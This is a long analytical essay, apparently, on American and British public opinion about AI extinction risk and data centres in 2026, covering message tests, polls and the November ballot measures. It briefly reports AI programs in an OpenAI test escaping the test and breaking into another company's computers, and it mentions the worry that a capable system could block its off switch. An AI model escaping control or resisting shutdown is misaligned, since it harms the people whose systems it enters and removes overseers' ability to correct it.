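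The August result gives some support to both sides of the argument about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues said people need something concrete to imagine, and the break-in gave them that. They also expected people to shut out a threat to their own lives, but these listeners did not. Many brought up *2001*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script included an open admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and Engagious thinks this gave people a familiar reference point.

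The groups were small, and Engagious changed several things at once. Besides swapping the executives for the incident, it added the admission about science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing". Any of these changes, or a difference between the people who attended, could have made the second script work better. The evidence for the order is even weaker, because Engagious chose it before the first round and reports no comparison with any other order. We don't know whether a script that opened with Hugging Face would have done as well.

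Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning a few thousand people to four versions of the script, with the executives, the incident, both or neither. Comparing their responses would show how much the incident added and whether the executives helped or hurt.

### Why the optimistic script failed

Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development, and it did badly. Participants did not believe its promises of miraculous gains in health, lifespan, food production and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem, and they did not see it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

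The optimistic message may have failed more because it exaggerated than because it was optimistic. CBS News found in September that Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, so a claim that it will help find new drugs might have worked where the claim about exponentially longer lives failed. Engagious was also looking for the best argument for safety rules, and an AI company would probably write a better script for its own side.

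In Britain, hopeful messages also failed, but only after people had thought about them. Stone had people rate five policy messages from 0 to 100 as they listened. Messages that offered a positive vision, but named nobody responsible and gave no concrete plan, scored well at the time. Support later collapsed and split along party lines. A campaigner who looked only at the live ratings would have chosen a message that went on to lose support, and the same could be true of some passages that did well in the American groups.

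The highest-scoring British messages were about protecting copyright, investing in infrastructure and safeguarding workers. They scored between 71 and 76, and each named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. There were only five messages, each about a different policy, so Stone cannot fully separate the effect of a message's structure from the effect of its subject. British people may simply care about copyright. Still, the preference for a clear remedy matches what Engagious heard from American conservatives, who were responding to different messages in a different political system.

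### Whether people believe the messenger

AI executives have a credibility problem that ordinary campaigners do not. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that almost anything they say about AI's power sounds suspicious. If executives warn that future systems will be vastly more powerful, listeners ask why they are racing to build them, and critics take the warning as hypocrisy or marketing. But their companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so the warnings may rest on evidence that nobody else has.

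The September poll by Public First for Politico asked whether people in the AI industry who warn of extinction believe their own warnings. About half of Americans thought they do, The Express Tribune reports, and 26% thought they are trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. The French results were almost the same, at 49.2% and 25.4% according to Clubic, although 34.2% of French 25- to 34-year-olds suspected marketing.

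Reports differ on whose warnings the question was about. The articles with the American figures refer to AI leaders, while Clubic refers to employees of AI laboratories. Engineers and chief executives have different reasons to speak, so the answers may not apply equally to both.

Landymore concludes that the public "by and large" believes what AI leaders say. This slightly overstates the result, since only half of people believed them and about a quarter chose neither answer. But the suspicion that they are marketing, though common in newspaper columns, is clearly a minority view.

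People can reasonably believe that AI leaders are sincere about the risk and still distrust them, because the leaders keep making a product they say might kill everyone. In the September poll by Quinnipiac University, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. If half the public thinks the warnings are sincere and 74% distrusts the leaders, then at least 24% (50 + 74 − 100) must hold both views, and the true share is probably higher.

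Distrust of business does not fully explain why conservatives dismissed the executives in July. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before, and that Republicans are the most trusting political group. Perhaps conservatives trust companies to use AI sensibly and so don't believe the executives' frightening claims. They may also have disliked these three men in particular. Among adults under 30, the share with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

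Politicians and officials can't easily replace the executives as messengers. In Stone's survey, 85% of Britons wanted stronger laws on AI, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* found that 70% of Californians want strong, enforceable laws, though many suspect that the industry has already captured the legislators who would write them. People in both places want someone independent of the companies to be in charge, and may well want the warning to come from someone independent too.

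That last step is a guess. These polls measure whom people trust in general, not how they respond to the same warning from different speakers. Researchers could test that by giving everyone the same paragraph and randomly changing only the name underneath it. A chief executive, an engineer who had resigned, a professor with no ties to the industry and a local nurse would make a good comparison. The engineer would be the most interesting, because the huge audience for Coxon's post makes it tempting to send former employees to every meeting. There are few former employees, so a campaign that needs them to succeed will stay small.

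### Choosing words

People in AI safety have a vocabulary that few others use, and so do politicians. When Stone asked Britons to describe AI in their own words, they talked of brains, machines, monsters and fakes, while politicians and other elites talked of journeys, races and war. The most common metaphor among elites, AI as a journey or a path forward, accounted for 2.3% of what the public said. This suggests that "the AI race" means less to listeners than to the speaker, though it does not prove that a speech about monsters would be well received.

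"Dumber" failed in the Engagious groups because participants who used AI did not think it was making *them* dumber, so the message insulted them or seemed to be about somebody else. They did worry about AI's effect on children's education and development. "Dehumanizing" did much better, slightly more so with liberals, possibly because listeners hear it as a criticism of the technology and not of themselves.

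In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of Americans said it was important to have "guardrails", a word that is popular almost by definition. But people seem to be responding to more than a pleasant word. When Quinnipiac asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour.

### Writing a message for a lay listener

Someone who has worked on AI safety for years might begin like this:

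> Leading experts and the heads of the AI companies themselves warn that misaligned superintelligence is an existential risk to humanity. We cannot afford to lose this race, and we need more regulation before it is too late.

Nearly everything in the message has done badly in a test. The opening should change first, because jobs and children ranked highest in the MaxDiff test and extinction ranked last. Trippenbach and colleagues found that on these two themes, stating the risk worked better than appealing to what other people think. So the opening becomes "AI could take over much of the work people do for a living, and some teenagers have died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots," rather than "Most people are worried about what AI will do to jobs and children."

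The next change is to remove the executives from the message, because they didn't appeal to conservatives in July and most Americans distrust them. The message instead reads, "This summer, AI programs that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and broke into another company's computers. That sounds like science fiction, but it happened." Both sentences follow the August script, and naming OpenAI follows the British finding about specific actors. The evidence for the second sentence is weak, because Engagious added the admission about science fiction at the same time as the incident, so their effects can't be separated.

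The message can now introduce the larger danger: "AI companies are trying to build systems far more capable than we are. Someone could use one to make a biological weapon, or one could get out of our control, and in the worst case everybody dies." Misuse comes first because more people worry about it, and because messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction in the MaxDiff test.

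The suggested wording replaces "more regulation" with measures that a listener can picture: "Congress should make these companies let independent experts test their AI, report it when something goes wrong, and keep a way to switch it off." In the Engagious script, the Department of Energy does the testing. "Independent experts" may appeal to people who distrust both the companies and the bureaucracy, but no one has compared the two versions.

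The whole message now reads:

> AI could take over much of the work people do for a living, and some teenagers have died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. This summer, AI programs that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and broke into another company's computers. AI companies are trying to build systems far more capable than we are. Someone could use one to make a biological weapon, or one could get out of our control, and in the worst case everybody dies. Nobody knows how likely that is. Congress should make these companies let independent experts test their AI, report it when something goes wrong, and keep a way to switch it off.

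Including "Nobody knows how likely that is" is based on judgement alone. The sentence is true, and PauseAI also tells its members to stress uncertainty, but it could easily weaken the sentence before it. Dropping "misaligned" and "existential" is also a judgement, though a fairly safe one, since most listeners would need both words explained. Using the blunt phrase "everybody dies" is another judgement. A campaigner could say "a catastrophe" instead, but that would make the claim less clear. Data centres were in the Engagious script and are left out here only to keep the message under a minute. It is already more than three times as long as the first version, and a listener at a bus stop may not stay to hear all of it.

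Yudkowsky and Soares would object that the last sentence asks for far too little, and that a sufficiently capable system might prevent anyone from using the switch. Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence would have to ask for one there, but neither the MaxDiff test nor the dial tests indicate how people would react.

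## What drives opposition to data centres, and what framing changes

Engagious opened its script with problems people already have, including data centres. By August 2026, three quarters of American voters opposed an AI data centre near their home, more than twice the share who take the danger of extinction very seriously. Whether this opposition helps anyone who wants safer AI depends partly on whether people object to AI itself or to a large building that uses a lot of electricity and water.

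### A year of rising opposition

The best-known series of polls on data centres comes from Heatmap, a news site on energy and climate, which asks Americans about having one near where they live. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports that in the first poll, in autumn 2025, 43% would have supported one and 42% would have opposed it. Opposition reached 51% in February 2026, according to Futurism, and 71% about three months later. Common Dreams reports that it was 75% by mid-August, with 61% strongly opposed.

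Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a second series, made up of two surveys of about 1,300 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both surveys, Annenberg's full results show a rise of 12.5 points, so the increase can't be due to a different mix of people answering.

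In 2023, 69% of voters in Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centres, said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community. The Spokesman-Review reports that this share fell sharply when pollsters repeated the question, even in regions far from the cluster.

Polls taken at about the same time can give very different figures for opposition to data centres, depending on whether they offer a neutral answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found 65% opposed to an AI data centre in their community and 24% in favour. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports 71% opposed and about a quarter in favour. Annenberg found 49% opposed in the same season, but it let people say they neither supported nor opposed, and 30% did. Among people who took a side, between 70% and 74% were opposed in all three polls.

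The polling firm Public First gets lower figures. In its July poll for Politico, 41% opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Its August survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants America to build more data centres, found 46% opposed and 26% in favour. Even in that survey, a data centre was the least supported of ten kinds of project, behind power plants and shopping malls, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026).

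All of these polls asked people about their own area, but opinion about data centres nationally is less settled. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a March survey of 2,187 people in which 35% supported a national ban on data centres, 20% opposed one and 45% were not sure. About 10% backed a ban at some level of government and also supported a data centre in their own county, which the ban would have stopped. A Politico poll from early 2026, reported by E&E News, found that a majority favoured building data centres in the United States. But by June a plurality wanted the country to stop building them, according to *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026). A campaigner who quotes a local figure of 70% as support for a national moratorium therefore overstates that support considerably.

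### Whether people object to the buildings or to AI

People who explain their opposition to data centres mostly talk about resources. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents chose electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the interviewers offered only those three reasons, so nobody could choose AI.

Gallup asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned excessive use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. About one in five mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the rest had concerns about AI. Masley bases his view of the backlash on written answers to a Heatmap poll, in which respondents rarely mentioned AI safety.

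Open questions, unlike lists, can miss reasons that matter to people, because people write down the first thing that comes to mind and stop. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia, used both methods on the same 3,200 people. When asked to explain their view, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". Everyone also rated how far five factors, including AI development, had influenced their judgement, and close to 80% of opponents said that all five had. So AI looks like either a minor reason or one that most opponents share, depending on whether the question mentions it.

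Few people base their views of data centres on experience of one. In a survey of 6,872 voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, reported by Fortune (2026), 8% knew of a data centre near their home and another 15% thought there might be one, while 67% cited energy bills as a concern. Pew estimates that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, so many of them presumably don't know it is there. Most opponents must have formed their opinion from the news, from friends or from their view of the technology companies. Few of them are complaining about noise they have heard, but their worry about bills may still be well founded, since a data centre can raise prices across a region.

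The polling firms disagree about how to interpret these findings. The head of Embold Research, which runs Heatmap's poll, told Pluribus News that growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs". Gallup's figures don't fit this explanation well. Among people worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% opposed a local data centre, compared with 65% of those who were not worried. The gap was much wider between people who were worried about the environment and those who were not, at 78% and 52%.

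*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports a November 2025 survey in which YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a data centre would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life in their area. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices, but accounting for the other beliefs halved that difference. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else. But saying a project would make life worse is close to saying one opposes it, so this result is less informative than it sounds. The survey also left out people's views of AI, so it can't show how much those matter.

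Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres than other people are. Pessimists about AI dislike other kinds of project too, but the gap is far wider for data centres, so general negativity doesn't fully explain it. The University of Virginia researchers reached a similar conclusion from an experiment in which they randomly assigned people to judge a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but when they judged a data centre they were judging the AI industry. The researchers could randomise the facility but not people's opinion of the industry, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that people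 judged data centres differently.

The comparison with power stations supports the same conclusion. In Gallup's March survey, 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area, while 71% opposed a data centre. A column in the Washington Examiner cites Heatmap polling in which people were more willing to live near a coal plant than an AI data centre. A coal plant pollutes the air around it much more, so people either badly misjudge what data centres do, dislike something besides the physical effects, or, probably, both.

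Anger at AI does not seem to explain all of the rise in opposition, however, because Annenberg found no sign that people had turned against AI. Between its two surveys, the share who expected AI to affect the country badly went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also barely changed. Heavy AI users were much less gloomy about AI than people who never used it, but 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. Other polls differ on this last point. In June, 54% of weekly AI users favoured building data centres, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026).

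Fear of extinction explains little of the rise, because opposition had reached 75% in Heatmap's poll before Coxon resigned. Public First calls the strength of the opposition a "uniquely American phenomenon at the moment", yet the French are about as likely as Americans to see a risk that AI will destroy humanity. Many people evidently have that fear without opposing data centres.

These findings seem to conflict mainly because pollsters treat the building and its purpose as competing explanations for opposition. A woman might sincerely tell an interviewer that she opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill, yet accept the same increase for a hospital because she values hospitals and sees little value in AI. Her opposition depends on both the cost and what she gets for it, but people asked for their reasons will usually mention only the cost.

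Pollsters can separate objections to data centres' water use and electricity costs from objections to AI by removing one and seeing who still objects. Third Way, a centrist think tank, asked Americans about data centres that would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to customers. 43% supported building them in their state and 41% were opposed. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) found that 60% of voters supported building data centres to keep email storage free, but support was lower when the purpose was AI. The two polls differ too much to compare their figures directly, but they suggest that removing either AI or the water use and electricity costs would win over some opponents and leave many others.

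The news about bills and water probably explains why opposition to data centres grew so fast in 2026, while many people's existing dislike of AI helps explain why they were so ready to believe the worst. This is partly a guess. If it is correct, Masley accurately describes the reasons people give, but he would be wrong to infer from them that people's view of AI hardly matters.

### Giving people context for the numbers

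Masley and others who defend data centres often argue that people would worry less if they could compare the figures with something familiar. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) tested this claim on 2,247 registered voters from YouGov's panel in December 2025.

All participants read that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt hours of electricity in July 2022 to train an AI model. One randomly chosen third also read that this much water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, or supply seven typical golf courses for a month. Another third also read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminium smelter for a month. The last third read only the raw figures.

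The comparisons made little difference. In each group, over 60% opposed a data centre in their area and more than a quarter were not sure. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, though. With about 750 people in each group and 60% opposed, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 750) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The comparisons may also have both reassured and worried the same reader. Seven golf courses sounds like a small amount of water for a huge industrial site, but 17 Olympic pools sounds like a lot, and 100,000 homes is a whole city. Clark and Halsey therefore didn't really test Masley's approach, which would compare a data centre only with larger users of water. They also didn't include a group who saw no figures, so we can't tell whether the raw numbers themselves put people off.

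The Rainey Center, by contrast, says that opposition "crumbles when voters get the facts". In May 2026 it told 1,010 registered voters that modern data centres recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. Of these voters, 37% said the information made them more supportive and 6% less, which the centre reports as a net shift of 31 points.

The Rainey Center asked people whether they had changed their minds instead of measuring the change, a weakness it shares with Wilson's pilot on extinction. All eight of its arguments for data centres scored between +24 and +37. Even the lowest-scoring argument, that data centres built in China would give the Chinese government access to Americans' family photos, apparently won over far more people than it lost. If these shifts were real and could be added together, hardly any opposition would be left.

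Still, the Rainey Center told its voters that the data centre would need very little new water, whereas Clark and Halsey offered a new way to think about a given amount of water. Someone who dislikes waste has a reason to change her mind if she believes the Rainey Center's claim. It would be well worth testing whether that claim changes minds, in a randomised trial with a control group.

Information about AI's energy use can change opinions about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) analysed answers from 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. One group read that AI could help cut energy use and carbon emissions in buildings, another read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and a control group read neither text. All three groups then rated AI's effect on the environment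 from −100 to +100.

The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the score by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Whether the text credited a scientist or a news article made almost no difference. Effects on policy views were smaller. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on the same kind of scale. The positive text reduced it by 4.2 points, but that reduction could be due to chance.

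The negative text also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, although it discussed only electricity and climate. The positive text had no such wider effect. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about data centres, and the two texts differed in topic as well as tone, since one was about buildings and the other about AI in general. But the experiment suggests that a complaint about power use can make people more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

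Annenberg's surveys make it doubtful that this happens on a large scale. Americans heard a lot about data centres' power use in the first half of 2026, but their overall view of AI did not get worse. The effect in the experiment may have faded within days, or the people most likely to react may have heard the argument before Annenberg's first survey.

The Irish comparison also did not fail as Clark and Halsey's comparisons did, because Brodeur and colleagues compared people who read a whole text with people who read none. An article about electricity can change minds even if choosing between "110 gigawatt hours" and "100,000 homes" makes little difference.

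### Attaching conditions

The largest shifts in these polls come from changing the project that people are judging. The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, announced in June 2026 that safety guardrails had reduced opposition to local data centres from 57% to 38%. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions, which it put to 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. They had to choose between two options three times in a row:

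| The two options | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow data centres with no AI rules, or do not allow them | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| Allow data centres with no AI rules, or with AI guardrails | 6% | 73% | 20% |
| Do not allow data centres, or allow them with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

The "Do not allow" option is worded identically in the first and third rows, so the 19-point fall comes from changing the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's own summary, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls this "the same ban, two framings". But guardrails change the policy itself, so a voter can consistently accept a data centre with rules and refuse one without them.

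The toplines show no sign of random assignment, so every respondent apparently answered all three questions, after more than a dozen others on AI risk and regulation. Two of those earlier questions had already offered "regulatory guardrails", one as an alternative to no regulation and the other as an alternative to a ban. By then respondents could see what the survey was about, and some may have chosen guardrails again to be consistent or because guardrails looked like a sensible compromise. To measure the effect of framing properly, the institute would need to give each person only one randomly chosen version, near the start of the survey.

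The option without AI rules also combines the data centre with a policy that AI producers would face no additional regulation and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Some people probably rejected that policy. A question about the data centre alone would have been a better baseline.

The press release, AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), overstates the results. It says the regulated data centre wins "majority support", but only 47% supported it. It also says that majorities in both parties would accept a local data centre with guardrails, but those figures come from the question in the middle row, which didn't let people refuse the data centre. When they could refuse it, Democrats split 44% to 44%.

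Despite these faults, the result suggests that some people object to AI as well as to the data centres themselves. At least 19% of voters stopped choosing a ban when the survey offered the guardrails, which apply to AI systems and would do nothing about water, noise or electricity prices. It is harder to tell which danger these voters had in mind, because the guardrails included transparency rules and retraining for workers as well as protection against extreme risks, so someone worried only about losing their job could have chosen them.

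ARI, another group that wants AI regulation, also offered a middle option in its *Data Center National Polling* (2026). In July, 42% of 2,202 registered voters said data centres bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules to protect residents. Another 29% wanted communities to limit construction, and 14% wanted communities to support it. ARI adds the first two figures and reports that 71% want stronger rules or limits. It would be just as accurate to add the 42% and the 14% and report that 56% see benefits in data centres.

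Support also depends on the source of electricity. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found that 53% would support a nearby data centre powered mainly by wind, solar or other clean energy, and 28% would oppose it. With coal or gas, 31% would support it and 47% would oppose it. Blue Rose interviewed 5,428 people between 30 January and 3 February, according to Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026). Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so it has an interest in this result, but the difference is large.

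The way Blue Rose asked the question may explain some of the support for both versions. In a more general question, only 24% supported AI data centres close to where people live, and a third of those supporters did not want one near their own community. Coal is unlikely to have made data centres more popular, so people are probably readier to approve of a specific project than of data centres in general. If so, the 53% for the clean-power version also somewhat overstates general support.

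Setting conditions on data centres does not remove all opposition. The Third Way result shows that even a data centre with no water use and no effect on bills divides people almost evenly. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000 for each resident, or about $240 million for a typical county, and 22% would require more than $1 million. The offer was hypothetical, so people could name any price, but their answers suggest that a promise to cover electricity costs would leave a substantial minority opposed.

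People also want the conditions enforced. In the Rainey Center's poll, 56% supported a pledge by technology companies to provide their own power. Only 15% thought a voluntary pledge was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it law.

Conditions appear to change opinion more than comparisons with homes and golf courses do, but the evidence for conditions is weaker. Clark and Halsey randomised their comparisons, while the polls on guardrails and zero water use did not randomise their conditions. Survey respondents can also take a condition at face value, whereas people at a public meeting have to decide whether to believe the company. The safest conclusion is that comparisons change opinion little, and that promises probably change it more if people trust whoever enforces them.

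### Messages against data centres

Messages attacking data centres performed below average when Blue Rose tested messages for candidates for governor, even though many people oppose them. A message that attacked Trump and "Big Tech billionaires" for building data centres that raise bills and pollute the air increased support by 0.6 percentage points. A message about a Democratic governor who opposes projects that shift costs onto communities had the same effect.

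The most effective message was that people, not machines, should make important decisions about health care, job applications and legal rights, which raised support by 1.9 points. A promise to protect people from AI scams and deepfakes raised it by 1.7, and one about children's safety by 1.3. These effects are small, as is usual for a single political message, but messages about AI clearly did better than messages about data centres.

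Blue Rose ran this research early in 2026, before most of the rise in opposition, so the attacks might do better now. The attacks also mentioned party politics and billionaires, which the top messages mostly left out. Even so, the ranking gives campaigners some reason to doubt that data centres are the easiest way to get voters to listen about AI. Human control of important decisions worked better here than water use, and it is much closer to the safety argument.

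### Linking data centres to extinction

None of these studies tests how people respond when told that a nearby data centre could help to cause human extinction. The AI Policy Institute came closest, by including "protections against extreme risks" in a list of guardrails. Making this link could make opponents more determined and persuade them to support rules on AI models. It could also make a reasonable complaint about household bills sound absurd and put off undecided neighbours.

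An experiment could find out. Researchers would ask a random sample of adults about data centres and AI in a long survey on many subjects. A few weeks later, everyone would read this:

> A company wants to build a data centre five miles from your home. It would train AI systems there.

A third of them would read nothing more about the AI. Another third would also read, "Companies use these systems to write computer code, answer customers and examine medical scans." The rest would read, "Some of the researchers who build these systems warn that future versions could escape human control and kill everyone." The sentence about ordinary uses is a control, because any extra information about AI might change people's answers.

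Independently of this, a third of respondents would read that the company must pay all the electricity costs the data centre creates, and another third would read that independent experts must test the company's AI systems before release. The rest would read no condition. This would separate rules for the building from rules for AI, which the AI Policy Institute's questions did not do.

All participants would then say whether they supported the data centre, a national halt to data centre construction, and compulsory safety tests for AI models. They could then send a real message to their county board about data centres, to their member of Congress about AI, to both or to neither. Their choices would show whether people who dislike the data centre will also take the trouble to write about AI. Researchers would repeat the questions a month later.

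Each third of the sample needs about 2,050 people, or roughly 6,150 in all, to detect a 3-point difference in opposition between people who read the extinction sentence and people who read nothing more. That sample is too small to show whether the extinction sentence makes the safety condition more persuasive, because that comparison uses four groups of about 680 people each and has a margin of error of more than 7 points.

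The most useful results would come from people who opposed data centres in the first survey. If the extinction sentence made them more likely to support safety tests and write to Congress, campaigners would have good reason to raise the subject at public meetings. If it only increased their opposition to the data centre, safety campaigners would gain little from joining the local fight beyond stronger opposition to that building. If it made undecided people more willing to accept the data centre, local opponents would be wise to leave extinction out of their leaflets.

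## From belief to action, votes and party

People who think AI could kill everyone have nothing as definite to act on as opponents of a data centre, who can try to stop a particular building and write to a county board. In June 2026, very few of them treated AI as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

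That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, and about 4% who put it there without expecting extinction. So about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to how people ranked AI.

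Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives, and he compares the issue to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the right ended in 2022. Other explanations are possible. A voter might expect extinction but think no politician can prevent it, or might have told the pollster it was likely without having thought much about it.

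### Whether September raised AI's priority

The alarm of September 2026 put extinction in the news for weeks, but AI still ranked well below the cost of living that autumn. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. In an AP-NORC poll from 8 to 12 October, 35% named AI among their most important issues and 85% named the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

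These figures are much higher than The Argument's 6%, but voters could call as many issues important as they liked, while The Argument let them pick only two. The question format made a large difference in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the last days of the campaign. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that 42% of registered voters called limiting data centre construction very important or the most important issue. But when voters had to name the top issue for their vote, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves at most 13% for everything else, including AI.

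In an October Gallup poll, 30% of registered voters said data centre construction was extremely important to their vote. The economy and healthcare each got 50%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, and climate change came last of 11 issues with 29%.

The events of September therefore did not make AI a leading election issue. They may still have narrowed the gap between belief and priority, since 6% could have become 10% or 12% without these polls showing it. The Argument would have to repeat both its questions to find out. AI also faced unusually strong competition from other issues in October. The war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, and Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that 74% of Americans were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy, up from 43%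 in January. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

### What people did

LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 Opinium poll in which almost one in four adults in Britain said they had stopped using AI or cut down because of the warnings. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, it was around a third. The vast majority of these people had cut down rather than stopped.

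Opinium relied on people's own accounts of what they did and why, so the warnings probably had less effect than people reported. Someone who gave up a chatbot out of boredom may prefer to think they did so on principle. Even if the self-reports are accurate, far more people wanted somebody else to act than acted themselves. In the same poll, 37% of Britons wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether.

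In the United States, NBC found that AI use was rising. Use can rise even as worry grows, because many people need AI for work or have it built into software they already use. American liberals may be more hesitant to use it regularly. In March, before the alarm, YouGov (2026) found that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% compared with 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% compared with 28%). The poll can't show whether worry keeps liberals away from AI or whether people who have little use for it find it easier to worry.

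Using a chatbot less is also a weak form of pressure. It costs a company some revenue, but gives politicians no reason to pass a law. Opponents of data centres have put pressure on both companies and politicians. They helped stall or block at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026, in Grist). A stalled project may still go ahead, so the total overstates how much they stopped for good, but even a delay is expensive.

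Voters have also removed officials from office. In November, voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that Piqua's voters also banned data centres within the city by two to one.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

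On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts go as high as 47, perhaps because some towns voted on several proposals. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of people who voted on the measures rejected data centre development.

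Some accounts made the results sound more drastic than they were. One example is The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Only towns and counties voted, and the article itself counts at least six places that specifically banned construction. Many of the other measures applied only to centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or imposed a halt of as little as 180 days. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

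The industry's only victory was also smaller than it seemed, because the vote did not approve any construction. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, rejected a requirement for public hearings before officials approve large industrial projects.

The 77% is a poor estimate of national opinion, because campaigners tend to propose measures where people are already angry. More than half of these measures began as citizens' initiatives. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports an October poll by Ohio Northern University in which 57% of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and limits on the power that large centres use. But restrictions passed with 79% in Sunbury, 80% in Trenton and 87% in Perry, according to WVXU's *Here’s how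 every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Turnout may explain some of the gap, since opponents of data centres had more reason to vote.

According to Capital B, a group called Data Center Resistance said technology companies and their allies had outspent campaigners by about 100 to 1. Capital B gives no breakdown, so the figure may include money spent on candidates.

The measures will affect existing plans less than one might expect from the vote margins. In Ohio, projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead. Other states' laws often protect approved projects too, and owners of existing centres may be able to charge higher rents because competitors will find it harder to build. The new rules cover size, electricity, timing and public consent, but not how companies train or test AI. When WVXU's reporter asked Ohioans why they were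 voting for limits, they talked about bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials.

### Races fought over data centres and AI

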